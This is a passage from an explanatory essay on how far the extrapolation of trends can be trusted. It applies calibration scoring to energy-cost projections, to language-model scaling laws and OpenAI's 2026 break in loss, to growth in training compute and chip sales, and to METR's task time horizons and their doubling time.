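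They compare this with 2,905 projections of solar costs from nine teams that model the whole energy system. On average, the teams projected that costs would fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, to about a fifth of their 2010 level by 2020, while the most optimistic projection implied more than half. The teams did not offer these figures as forecasts, but all 2,905 underestimated the fall, so an error bar based on their spread would have missed the actual cost by a wide margin.

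Part of the reason is that such models often include a floor below which costs can never fall, and solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. Forecasters who cut off the tail of a distribution at a supposed limit run the same risk. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for cost floors and don't use them.

Four years later, though, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a cost floor for wind power. They collected costs by country and split them into components. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen in almost three decades of data. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, which should level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A single exponential fitted to the total would miss this slowdown. This floor has better support than the earlier ones because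 it is based on a component whose recorded costs haven't fallen.

Errors in the long-run backtest don't justify shifting forecasts toward faster progress. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few of their records were long enough to test this. The misses in the 2019 comparison were in the opposite direction, so the direction of past errors is no more useful here than it was for EIA's projections.

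### Which technologies have long records

These backtests probably understate the errors forecasters of a new technology should expect. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost histories they could find in the literature. Lafond and colleagues point out that much of the same collection came from published studies of learning curves, so it isn't a representative sample. People seldom track a product's cost for decades if it fails early. Chemicals also make up a large part of the data, and many of them come from a single 1972 book.

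The test for significant improvement adds its own bias because Farmer and Lafond applied it to each technology's full record, which nobody had at the time of the forecasts. A technology that improved for a few years and then stalled could fail the test and disappear from the sample, along with the forecasts that missed the stall. Way and colleagues estimate that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The bias is a small problem for a forecaster who already has a long and clearly improving series, but a bigger one for someone with two years of rapid growth on a new benchmark.

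Abrupt accelerations are also rare in the sample, though they happen elsewhere. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of the cost of launching payloads into orbit, tested for a structural break and found that costs have fallen more per doubling of total payload since about 2010.

Almost all the data are also yearly, so the backtests provide little evidence about fast changes. A yearly series would have only one or two points from the 20 months in which METR's doubling time nearly halved.

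## Extrapolating compute growth and scaling laws

Scaling laws are fitted to much denser data than a yearly cost series. A developer can train hundreds of small models in a few months, varying their size and training data, and fit a curve to how well each one predicts text. The developer then extends the curve to models far larger than any used to fit it.

### What the curves fit

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gave every correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92. This loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

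Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss fell roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the number of operations used in training. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

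$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute $C$ must trade model size against data. The loss is lowest when $\alpha A N^{-\alpha}=\beta B D^{-\beta}$. Combining this with the compute limit gives $N\propto C^{a}$ and $D\propto C^{1-a}$, where $a=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$.

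The five fitted numbers are uncertain, like the slope of any fitted line, but forecasters also have to account for what the formula leaves out. All the models in such a fit share one recipe (the same architecture, data and training method), which later models won't use. The formula predicts only the loss, which few people care about for its own sake.

### How precise the fits turned out to be

The 2020 paper estimated $a$ at about 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.5. With a thousand times as much compute, a developer following the first estimate would make the model 155 times as big and use 6.5 times as much data, while one following the second would multiply both by 32. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their estimate by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was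 trained with about the same compute.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" attributes much of its disagreement with OpenAI's earlier scaling laws to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The OpenAI group had not matched the schedule to the length of each run. An error of this kind affects every run in the fit, so the points can lie very close to a curve with the wrong slope. Speed-of-light experiments in the 1930s similarly agreed with one another but were all too low.

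Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $a$ in three ways. The third, which fits the formula above, had a reported interval of 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, fitted the formula again, and got 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. Their 80% interval was about 50 times wider than the original. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, an interval as narrow as the original would have needed about 2,500 times their 240 runs, or 600,000, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500.

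If the original range was an 80% interval, its standard deviation was about 0.0004, and the new estimate is about 150 standard deviations away. Rounding makes the exact figure meaningless, but even an interval twice as wide would give a normalised error of about 75. No widening factor from the physics or energy records is nearly large enough to cover this. Widening alone wouldn't have helped much, because even an interval 50 times wider around the original estimate, from 0.43 to 0.48, misses the new estimate of 0.513.

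A lead author on the 2022 paper later explained that the software searching for the best fit had stopped too early. In the bootstrap, each search barely moved from where it began, so the results hardly differed. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a second reconstruction, which gave a central value of about 0.50 and an interval 0.045 wide. The narrow interval came back when each resample started from the finished fit instead of from scratch. Shlyakhter would have called this error a blunder, and a reader could not have detected it from the published interval.

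The main result held, since the other two methods had also given about 0.5. But the faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio the DeepMind group used. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 and the original gives 1.92. Under the corrected formula, lowering the loss by that 0.05 from Chinchilla's level takes about ten times as much compute. If the model and the data both grow by a factor of 32, the gap widens to 0.09, mostly because the corrected fit has a higher floor (1.82, against 1.69 for the original).

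### Predictions that came out close

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. Before the training run finished, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a held-out sample of its own code by fitting a power law to smaller models, which had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The result lay almost exactly on the curve. This extrapolation spanned four orders of magnitude, far longer in relative terms than any in the energy or technology records.

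Such a prediction can be tight because the developer controls nearly everything that could go wrong. The small models used the same methods as the large one, repeated training runs give nearly the same loss, and the developer knows exactly how much compute the large run will use. The remaining uncertainty is the choice of curve, which small runs spread over several orders of magnitude test quite well. Still, this is one success, published by the company that achieved it, and developers have little reason to publish predictions that failed. The report also gave no interval that could be scored.

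A forecaster predicting the loss of the best model in 2030 controls neither its compute nor its training recipe. Compute has to be forecast too, but errors in that forecast have a limited effect. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold error changes the predicted loss by about 0.05 at Chinchilla's scale and by less at larger scales. Changes in the recipe are harder to handle. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data gave the same ability with 12 times less compute, and the newer model designs with 3.7 times less. If the two gains multiply, a scaling law fitted to 2019 data and model designs would have missed an improvement worth about 44 times more compute.

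Applying that figure to the largest models is itself an extrapolation. Patel and Han used up to $10^{19}$ operations, about 50 million times less than the $5\times10^{26}$ that Epoch AI estimates for the run behind Grok 4. They also had to compare the models by benchmark scores, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different data. Still, residuals around a fixed-recipe curve contain no information about how fast recipes will improve.

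### From loss to ability

Predictions of useful abilities from loss have been less reliable than predictions of loss itself. The GPT-4 Technical Report included one successful prediction of a coding score, but also said that some abilities remained hard to predict, including performance on a task where scores first fell and then rose as models grew.

Since then, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. The base model's loss is measured before this stage, so it doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science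 officer, has published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after the first stage, but stresses that it does not depend on the second.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). On this evidence, someone who forecast loss perfectly would still need another way to forecast about half of the growth in capability. Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, which are the subject of most forecasts.

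Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which summarizes figures OpenAI released in November 2026, gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between the two models, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rises only from about 40% to about 47%.

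### The break of 2026

Those figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist that proposes loss as a shared measure of progress for setting safety standards and publishes OpenAI's own record as a first step. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses that record for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The analysis fits two straight lines that meet at a date chosen by the fit, February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

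Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Suppose that a developer's effective compute, which counts improvements in the recipe as if they were extra operations, grows at a steady exponential rate $g$. With a law of the form $L=E+kC^{-b}$, the loss then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-b\,g\,(L-E)$$

The loss falls more slowly as it approaches the floor, so $g$ has to rise by a factor of more than 7.1 to make the loss fall 7.1 times faster. If OpenAI's effective compute had grown fivefold a year before the break, it would have had to grow about 90,000-fold a year afterwards, which is implausible. If it had grown by only 40% a year before the break, elevenfold a year afterwards would be enough.

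The second version fits a rival account of the break. The pseudonymous commenter gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), claims that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up. On this view the slow line of 2022 to 2025 reflects a slump and the fast line is partly a one-off recovery, so neither is a good guide to 2027. The early numbers give this some support, since the fitted slope implies a total fall of only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, less than the 0.08 fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3.

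Pachocki is more bullish. Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. Outsiders can't tell which account is right from the chart alone, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the break came from scale and how much from a better training recipe.

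Part of the break could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the record may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would make the slope before 2026 look too flat. Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. The sample also consists entirely of code, so a developer who trained on a larger share of code could lower this loss without a matching gain on other text. It would be surprising if any of these problems explained a sevenfold change, but they make the ratio of 7.1 much less certain than it looks.

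Nobody had published an interval for the old trend, so we can't calculate a normalised error for the miss. Someone with OpenAI's record in February 2026 who extended the old line to late November would have expected the loss to fall by 0.016, but the new line falls by 0.117 over the same nine months. The difference equals more than four years of progress at the old rate.

The choice of line makes an equally large difference to forecasts from here. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach that range in five or six months on the new slope and in about three years on the old one. An error bar around either line would leave out most of the difference between the two forecasts.

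### Growth in training compute

OpenAI had also published the best-known early extrapolation of compute. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months (a factor of 11.5 a year). It gave no interval for the growth rate.

The trend broke almost immediately. The largest run on the chart was DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017. OpenAI's own GPT-3 came out 31 months later and used at most about twice as much compute, while a 3.4-month doubling time implied more than 500 times as much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010, and Epoch AI estimates 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to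 6. Extrapolating the 3.4-month doubling time, or 11.5-fold annual growth, from 2018 to 2025 would therefore have overestimated compute by a factor of about 340 if actual growth was fivefold a year, and about 1,400 if it was 4.1-fold.

The 2018 line started at a breakthrough in image recognition that had made large training runs worthwhile and ended at an unusually expensive project, and both choices made the trend steeper. Most of the growth also had to come from rising spending, because chips don't become eleven times cheaper each year, and a budget can't keep growing that fast for long. The slowdown would not have surprised economists, but its timing was very uncertain.

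Later estimates vary a good deal with the period and with what exactly the researchers count:

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs (OpenAI's 2018 fit) | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Training compute of notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Total computing power of Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
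| Chip computing power sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Chip computing power sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6× | 4.6 months |
| Chip computing power sold per quarter | 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.5× | 9 months |

The Nvidia figure and all three chip sales figures come from Epoch AI, and the sales figures can be used to score a forecast properly. By January 2026, Epoch AI had fitted a single exponential to quarterly sales since 2022 and got growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, it reported growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is below that interval and down from roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT's release.

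On a logarithmic scale, the January interval extends about 0.21 on each side of its centre. Dividing by 1.645, the number of standard deviations in half of a 90% interval, gives a standard deviation of 0.127. The normalised error is then

$$x=\frac{\ln 2.5-\ln 3.3}{0.127}\approx-2.2$$

A normal distribution gives about a 3% chance of a miss at least this large in either direction. Shlyakhter's curve with $u=1$ gives about 21%, so a miss of this size would be ordinary in physics.

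The score needs caution because Epoch AI offered the January figure as a description of growth since 2022, and that description may well have been right. The two periods also overlap, and only the last two or three quarters of the later one were new data. Most of the slowdown was therefore already in the January data, but fitting a single straight line averaged it with the surge. The 90% interval contained neither the 2023 growth rate nor the rate since. Epoch AI calculated it from the standard error of the slope, which assumes one growth rate throughout.

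The January interval implies that quarterly sales would grow 20- to 69-fold over three years, compared with 16-fold at a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page lists a rate fairly close to the lower one for its other measure, total computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. That would put $x$ at about −1.9.

A short fit would have beaten the long one here, as it did for METR's time horizons in 2025. Farmer and Lafond, however, found that longer windows gave better forecasts for most of the technologies in their set of 53, and two AI series chosen with hindsight are weak evidence against that finding. Still, the two series suggest that a forecaster should fit both a short and a long window and treat a large disagreement between the fits as part of the uncertainty.

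Chip sales also limit how long the trend in training compute can continue. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, its share of the world's new chips must double every year. Longer runs and better use of each chip can delay the limit for a while, but after five years the share would have to be 32 times larger than today. The interval of 4 to 6 for annual growth in training compute is therefore a poor guide to the early 2030s, however good the fit. Spending growth is a similar reason for caution. The same Epoch AI page puts growth in compute spending at about 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI, and those budgets cover far more than single training runs.

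Epoch AI sometimes publishes an interval meant for forecasting. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for computing power in a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and gave a 90% prediction interval around the trend. The fit used ten observations from less than two years. If these records behave like the random walks in Farmer and Lafond's model, uncertainty about the growth rate accounts for about two thirds of the variance in a forecast to 2030.

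## Extrapolating benchmark scores and task time horizons

Loss is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, so many forecasters extrapolate benchmark scores instead. Raw scores are hard to extrapolate because they stop at 100%, models reach the top of each new benchmark faster than the last, and one more point near the top may take far more ability than one in the middle. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. If that is right, whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the measure chosen.

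Some researchers convert scores to a scale without a ceiling, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$. Each question $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

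Fitting these numbers together lets us compare models that took different tests, but the resulting units are arbitrary. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the mathematics index and GPT-5 scores 150 because Epoch AI chose those two numbers to set the scale.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. This measure comes from outside the test and is easy to understand, but METR has to time people first.

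### From human hours to a doubling time

METR's first task set, in March 2025, had 170 tasks. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. One of the longer ones was an eight-hour job to make a trading program run thirty times faster. METR had professionals with about five years' experience try the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If nobody had succeeded at a task, researchers estimated its length. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the lengths in METR's later set of 228 tasks were expert estimates.

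Each model then tries each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success $p$ to the task's length $t$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. This implies a $\beta$ of about 1, so the model should complete about one in five four-hour tasks.

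Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so nothing in the method forces the points to lie on a line.

The published 95% interval came only from resampling tasks and runs, so it leaves out errors in the human times, the choice of curve and the choice of models. Kwa and colleagues included most of these in a separate analysis of when models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours), which gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Using only the 2024–2025 models gave earlier dates, with half the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

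*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, leading models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Two more doublings would bring the task length to a working month. At the current pace, models would reach that around the middle of 2027, more than a year before the long-run interval begins.

Long-range forecast dates depend mostly on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues calculated the effect for OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and needed about eight more doublings to reach a month. Halving the estimate of o1's horizon would delay the forecast date by 0.6 years, while doubling the estimated doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

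### Intervals that grew with the models

The intervals for single models are much wider than the interval for the trend, and they widened as fewer tasks remained that were hard for the models. METR's larger task set had cut the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the upper end at 5.5 times the estimate.

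To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails about half the time. It had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. A few long tasks therefore determine where the curve for Opus 4.6 crosses 50%. When resampling leaves out the ones that the model failed, the crossing point moves to a much longer task length. The interval's upper end, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it is an extrapolation. The interval is so lopsided because the many shorter tasks constrain its lower end.

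In a March 2026 research note, METR gives an example of how much a few tasks can change a time horizon estimate. About 15% of its tasks are public, and leaving them out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the RE-Bench tasks, a handful of machine-learning problems. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its runs, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

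These intervals are uninformative, but they don't look overconfident. METR tried many other reasonable ways to analyse the data, and the results generally stayed inside the intervals. The interval for the slope needs more scrutiny.

### Scoring the 2025 doubling time

The 2025 paper's 95% interval for the doubling time, 171 to 249 days around an estimate of 212, is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so on a logarithmic scale the standard deviation is $\ln(249/171)/3.92=0.096$. Scored against the 110 days that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026, the estimate has a normalised error of

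$$x=\frac{\ln(110/212)}{0.096}\approx-6.8$$

On this scale the interval extends further below 212 days than above it. Using only the lower half gives an $x$ of −6.0. A miss of six standard deviations happens about once in 500 million forecasts under a normal distribution, compared with about once in 130 on Shlyakhter's curve for physical measurements and about once in nine on the curve for population projections. The lower half of the interval would have had to be about three times as wide to reach 110 days.

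This is one case, and people discuss it partly because it missed by so much. As a description of 2019 to early 2025, though, the 212 days has stood up well. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, still put the historical doubling time at about 210 days, but found that progress in 2025 had been faster. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on a discussion forum after METR enlarged its task set, got 4.3 months from the newer data. The estimates for different periods are:

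| Models covered | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 only | 104 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 only | 185 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| Enlarged task set, early 2026 | 131 days (95% interval 113–155) | *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* |
| November 2026 update | 110 days | Kinniment and colleagues |

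The two figures for 2024 differ by nearly a factor of two, as one would expect from a handful of models. Every estimate from later data is well below the original interval's lower bound of 171 days. The note on METR's site by one of the paper's main authors reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after publication, or one doubling every three and a half months, but still gives the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months.

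The original paper contained another sign of the break besides the short doubling time for 2024. Its two newest leading models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lay above the trend line, but Kwa and colleagues found the gap hard to distinguish from noise.

### A break in the trend or a fault in the measure

A measurement error could produce the same pattern, but only if the error grew over time. The error would grow this way if METR had overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks, which only the newest models can complete.

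In METR's March note, about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. With this much noise, the lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, because an upward error can move a task to the top of the list. METR's rough correction would lower the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

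Even the largest of these corrections would leave most of the acceleration. Doubling every 3.6 months gives 5.6 doublings over the 20 months between the two METR publications. Lowering only the final horizon by 30% leaves 5.0 doublings, or one every 4.0 months. Lowering it by 60% leaves 4.2 doublings, or one every 4.7 months, which is still much faster than one every seven months.

The note also examines the fitting method, which had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty inflated the horizons of the strongest models, and removing it lowered them by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent horizons by up to 35%. Careless failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's measured horizon, because the standard curve has to become shallower to fit them, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes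 with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's corrections lowered them. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, and it would have to change by nearly 50% to explain the drop from 212 to 110 days.

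ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might affect the estimated doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, recent progress would look slower than it was, and the true acceleration would be larger than measured.

The uneven difficulty scale that Nguyen and Fithian found doesn't explain the acceleration either. GPT-4's 4-minute horizon was near the bottom of the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and o1's was just above the top. That stretch should therefore have made progress look too fast before 2025, yet horizons grew faster after models had passed it.

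The best evidence for a real break comes from measures that don't use human times. Epoch AI tested four measures: its general capabilities index, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola, using the data up to some date. It measured how well the curves predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This backtest is like those of the long-run technology trends but covers only a few years.

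Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. The best fit used two lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They appeared in 2024, so a forecaster at the start of that year couldn't have fitted these two lines. The test is evidence that a break occurred, but not that anyone could have predicted it from the earlier data. Several accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI couldn't estimate the current growth rate precisely.

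WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't concentrated on training for such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that progress sped up in every ability when it did in coding and mathematics. Developers have targeted both, and both suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically.

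*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, expected the faster pace to give way to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer expand as quickly. Kwa and colleagues had also considered that the gains of 2024 and 2025 might be a one-time boost. By November 2026 the slowdown hadn't started, and horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, the rate in the post's title.

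### Which curve to extend

Even a forecaster who accepts the newer data still has to choose a curve. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* combines item response theory with a curve for how ability changes over time. Four curves fitted the past about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart. The post compares dates for a horizon of 125 years, a level that it links to the AI Futures Project's threshold for an automated coder:

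| Curve | Average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (steady doubling) | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic (steadily accelerating) | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating (levels off) | almost never | none |

The interval for steady doubling is 28 months wide. The three curves that reach a 125-year horizon together span 63 months, and the fourth gives no date because it never reaches that horizon. Each interval includes uncertainty about its curve's parameters but assumes that the curve is right, as METR's 2025 interval did. The choice of curve matters less for nearer dates. For a one-month horizon, the average dates from the straight line and the quadratic are only ten months apart.

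A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the earlier years badly. The post's author then refitted the curves to all the models, and the fits remained close. All of them fit poorly at the same kink, from around the time of o1, which a single smooth curve can't follow.

One argument for acceleration doesn't depend on the fit. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. But this doesn't help predict when that would happen. The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date, and the data barely changed the date assumed at the start.

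The practical response is to spread probability over several curves. Widening the interval around one curve captures some of the same uncertainty, but it adds as much probability on the slow side as on the fast side, even if there is no reason to expect a slowdown.

### What the hours stand for

The measured growth rate depends on the definition of the horizon. People also fail long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Resampling tasks would not reveal a disagreement of this size.

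Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. According to the METR author's note, they are about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with whether a model succeeded at it, although price should be a reasonable guide to how long the work takes. The note also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures may take more effort to fix.

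METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or limited resources. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success rates fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. They rose about as fast over time on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which is reassuring about the slope of the trend. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy, so applying the trend to research means extrapolating over messiness as well as time.

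*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on internal use of their models. Naam uses the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and projects METR's trend from Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the same models, the projected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The projection for the best model available on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes.

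Several things could explain much of the gap even if both sets of numbers are right. One is that METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the work. If the companies use their own engineers' times instead, the same task will look several times shorter. When METR tested people on real fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

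Some real requests are also impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. For a model with a success curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the 80% horizon would fall to a quarter of its length if 15% of requests were impossible, and to zero if 20% were.

The 80% horizon is also harder to estimate than the 50% one. For one recent model, METR's figure was 42 minutes. The forum reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task, because some tasks are far harder for AI than their length suggests. A statistician who works with METR objected that the low figure partly reflects noise in the estimated task lengths. He had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. If the true 80% horizon is near 5 minutes, much of Naam's gap comes from the benchmark's own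 80% figures.

A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing its slope. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at the current pace, so real work inside OpenAI would lag the benchmark by about that long. Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. If that continued, no fixed delay would be enough. But four months is a short time, in which a doubling time of 3.6 months predicts only about 2.2-fold growth, and METR's intervals for single models are far wider than that.

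METR's November update also provides some direct evidence on work that is hard to grade automatically. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, which its researchers then judged. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said the weakness on open-ended tasks was unsurprising and welcomed the move to more creative tests.

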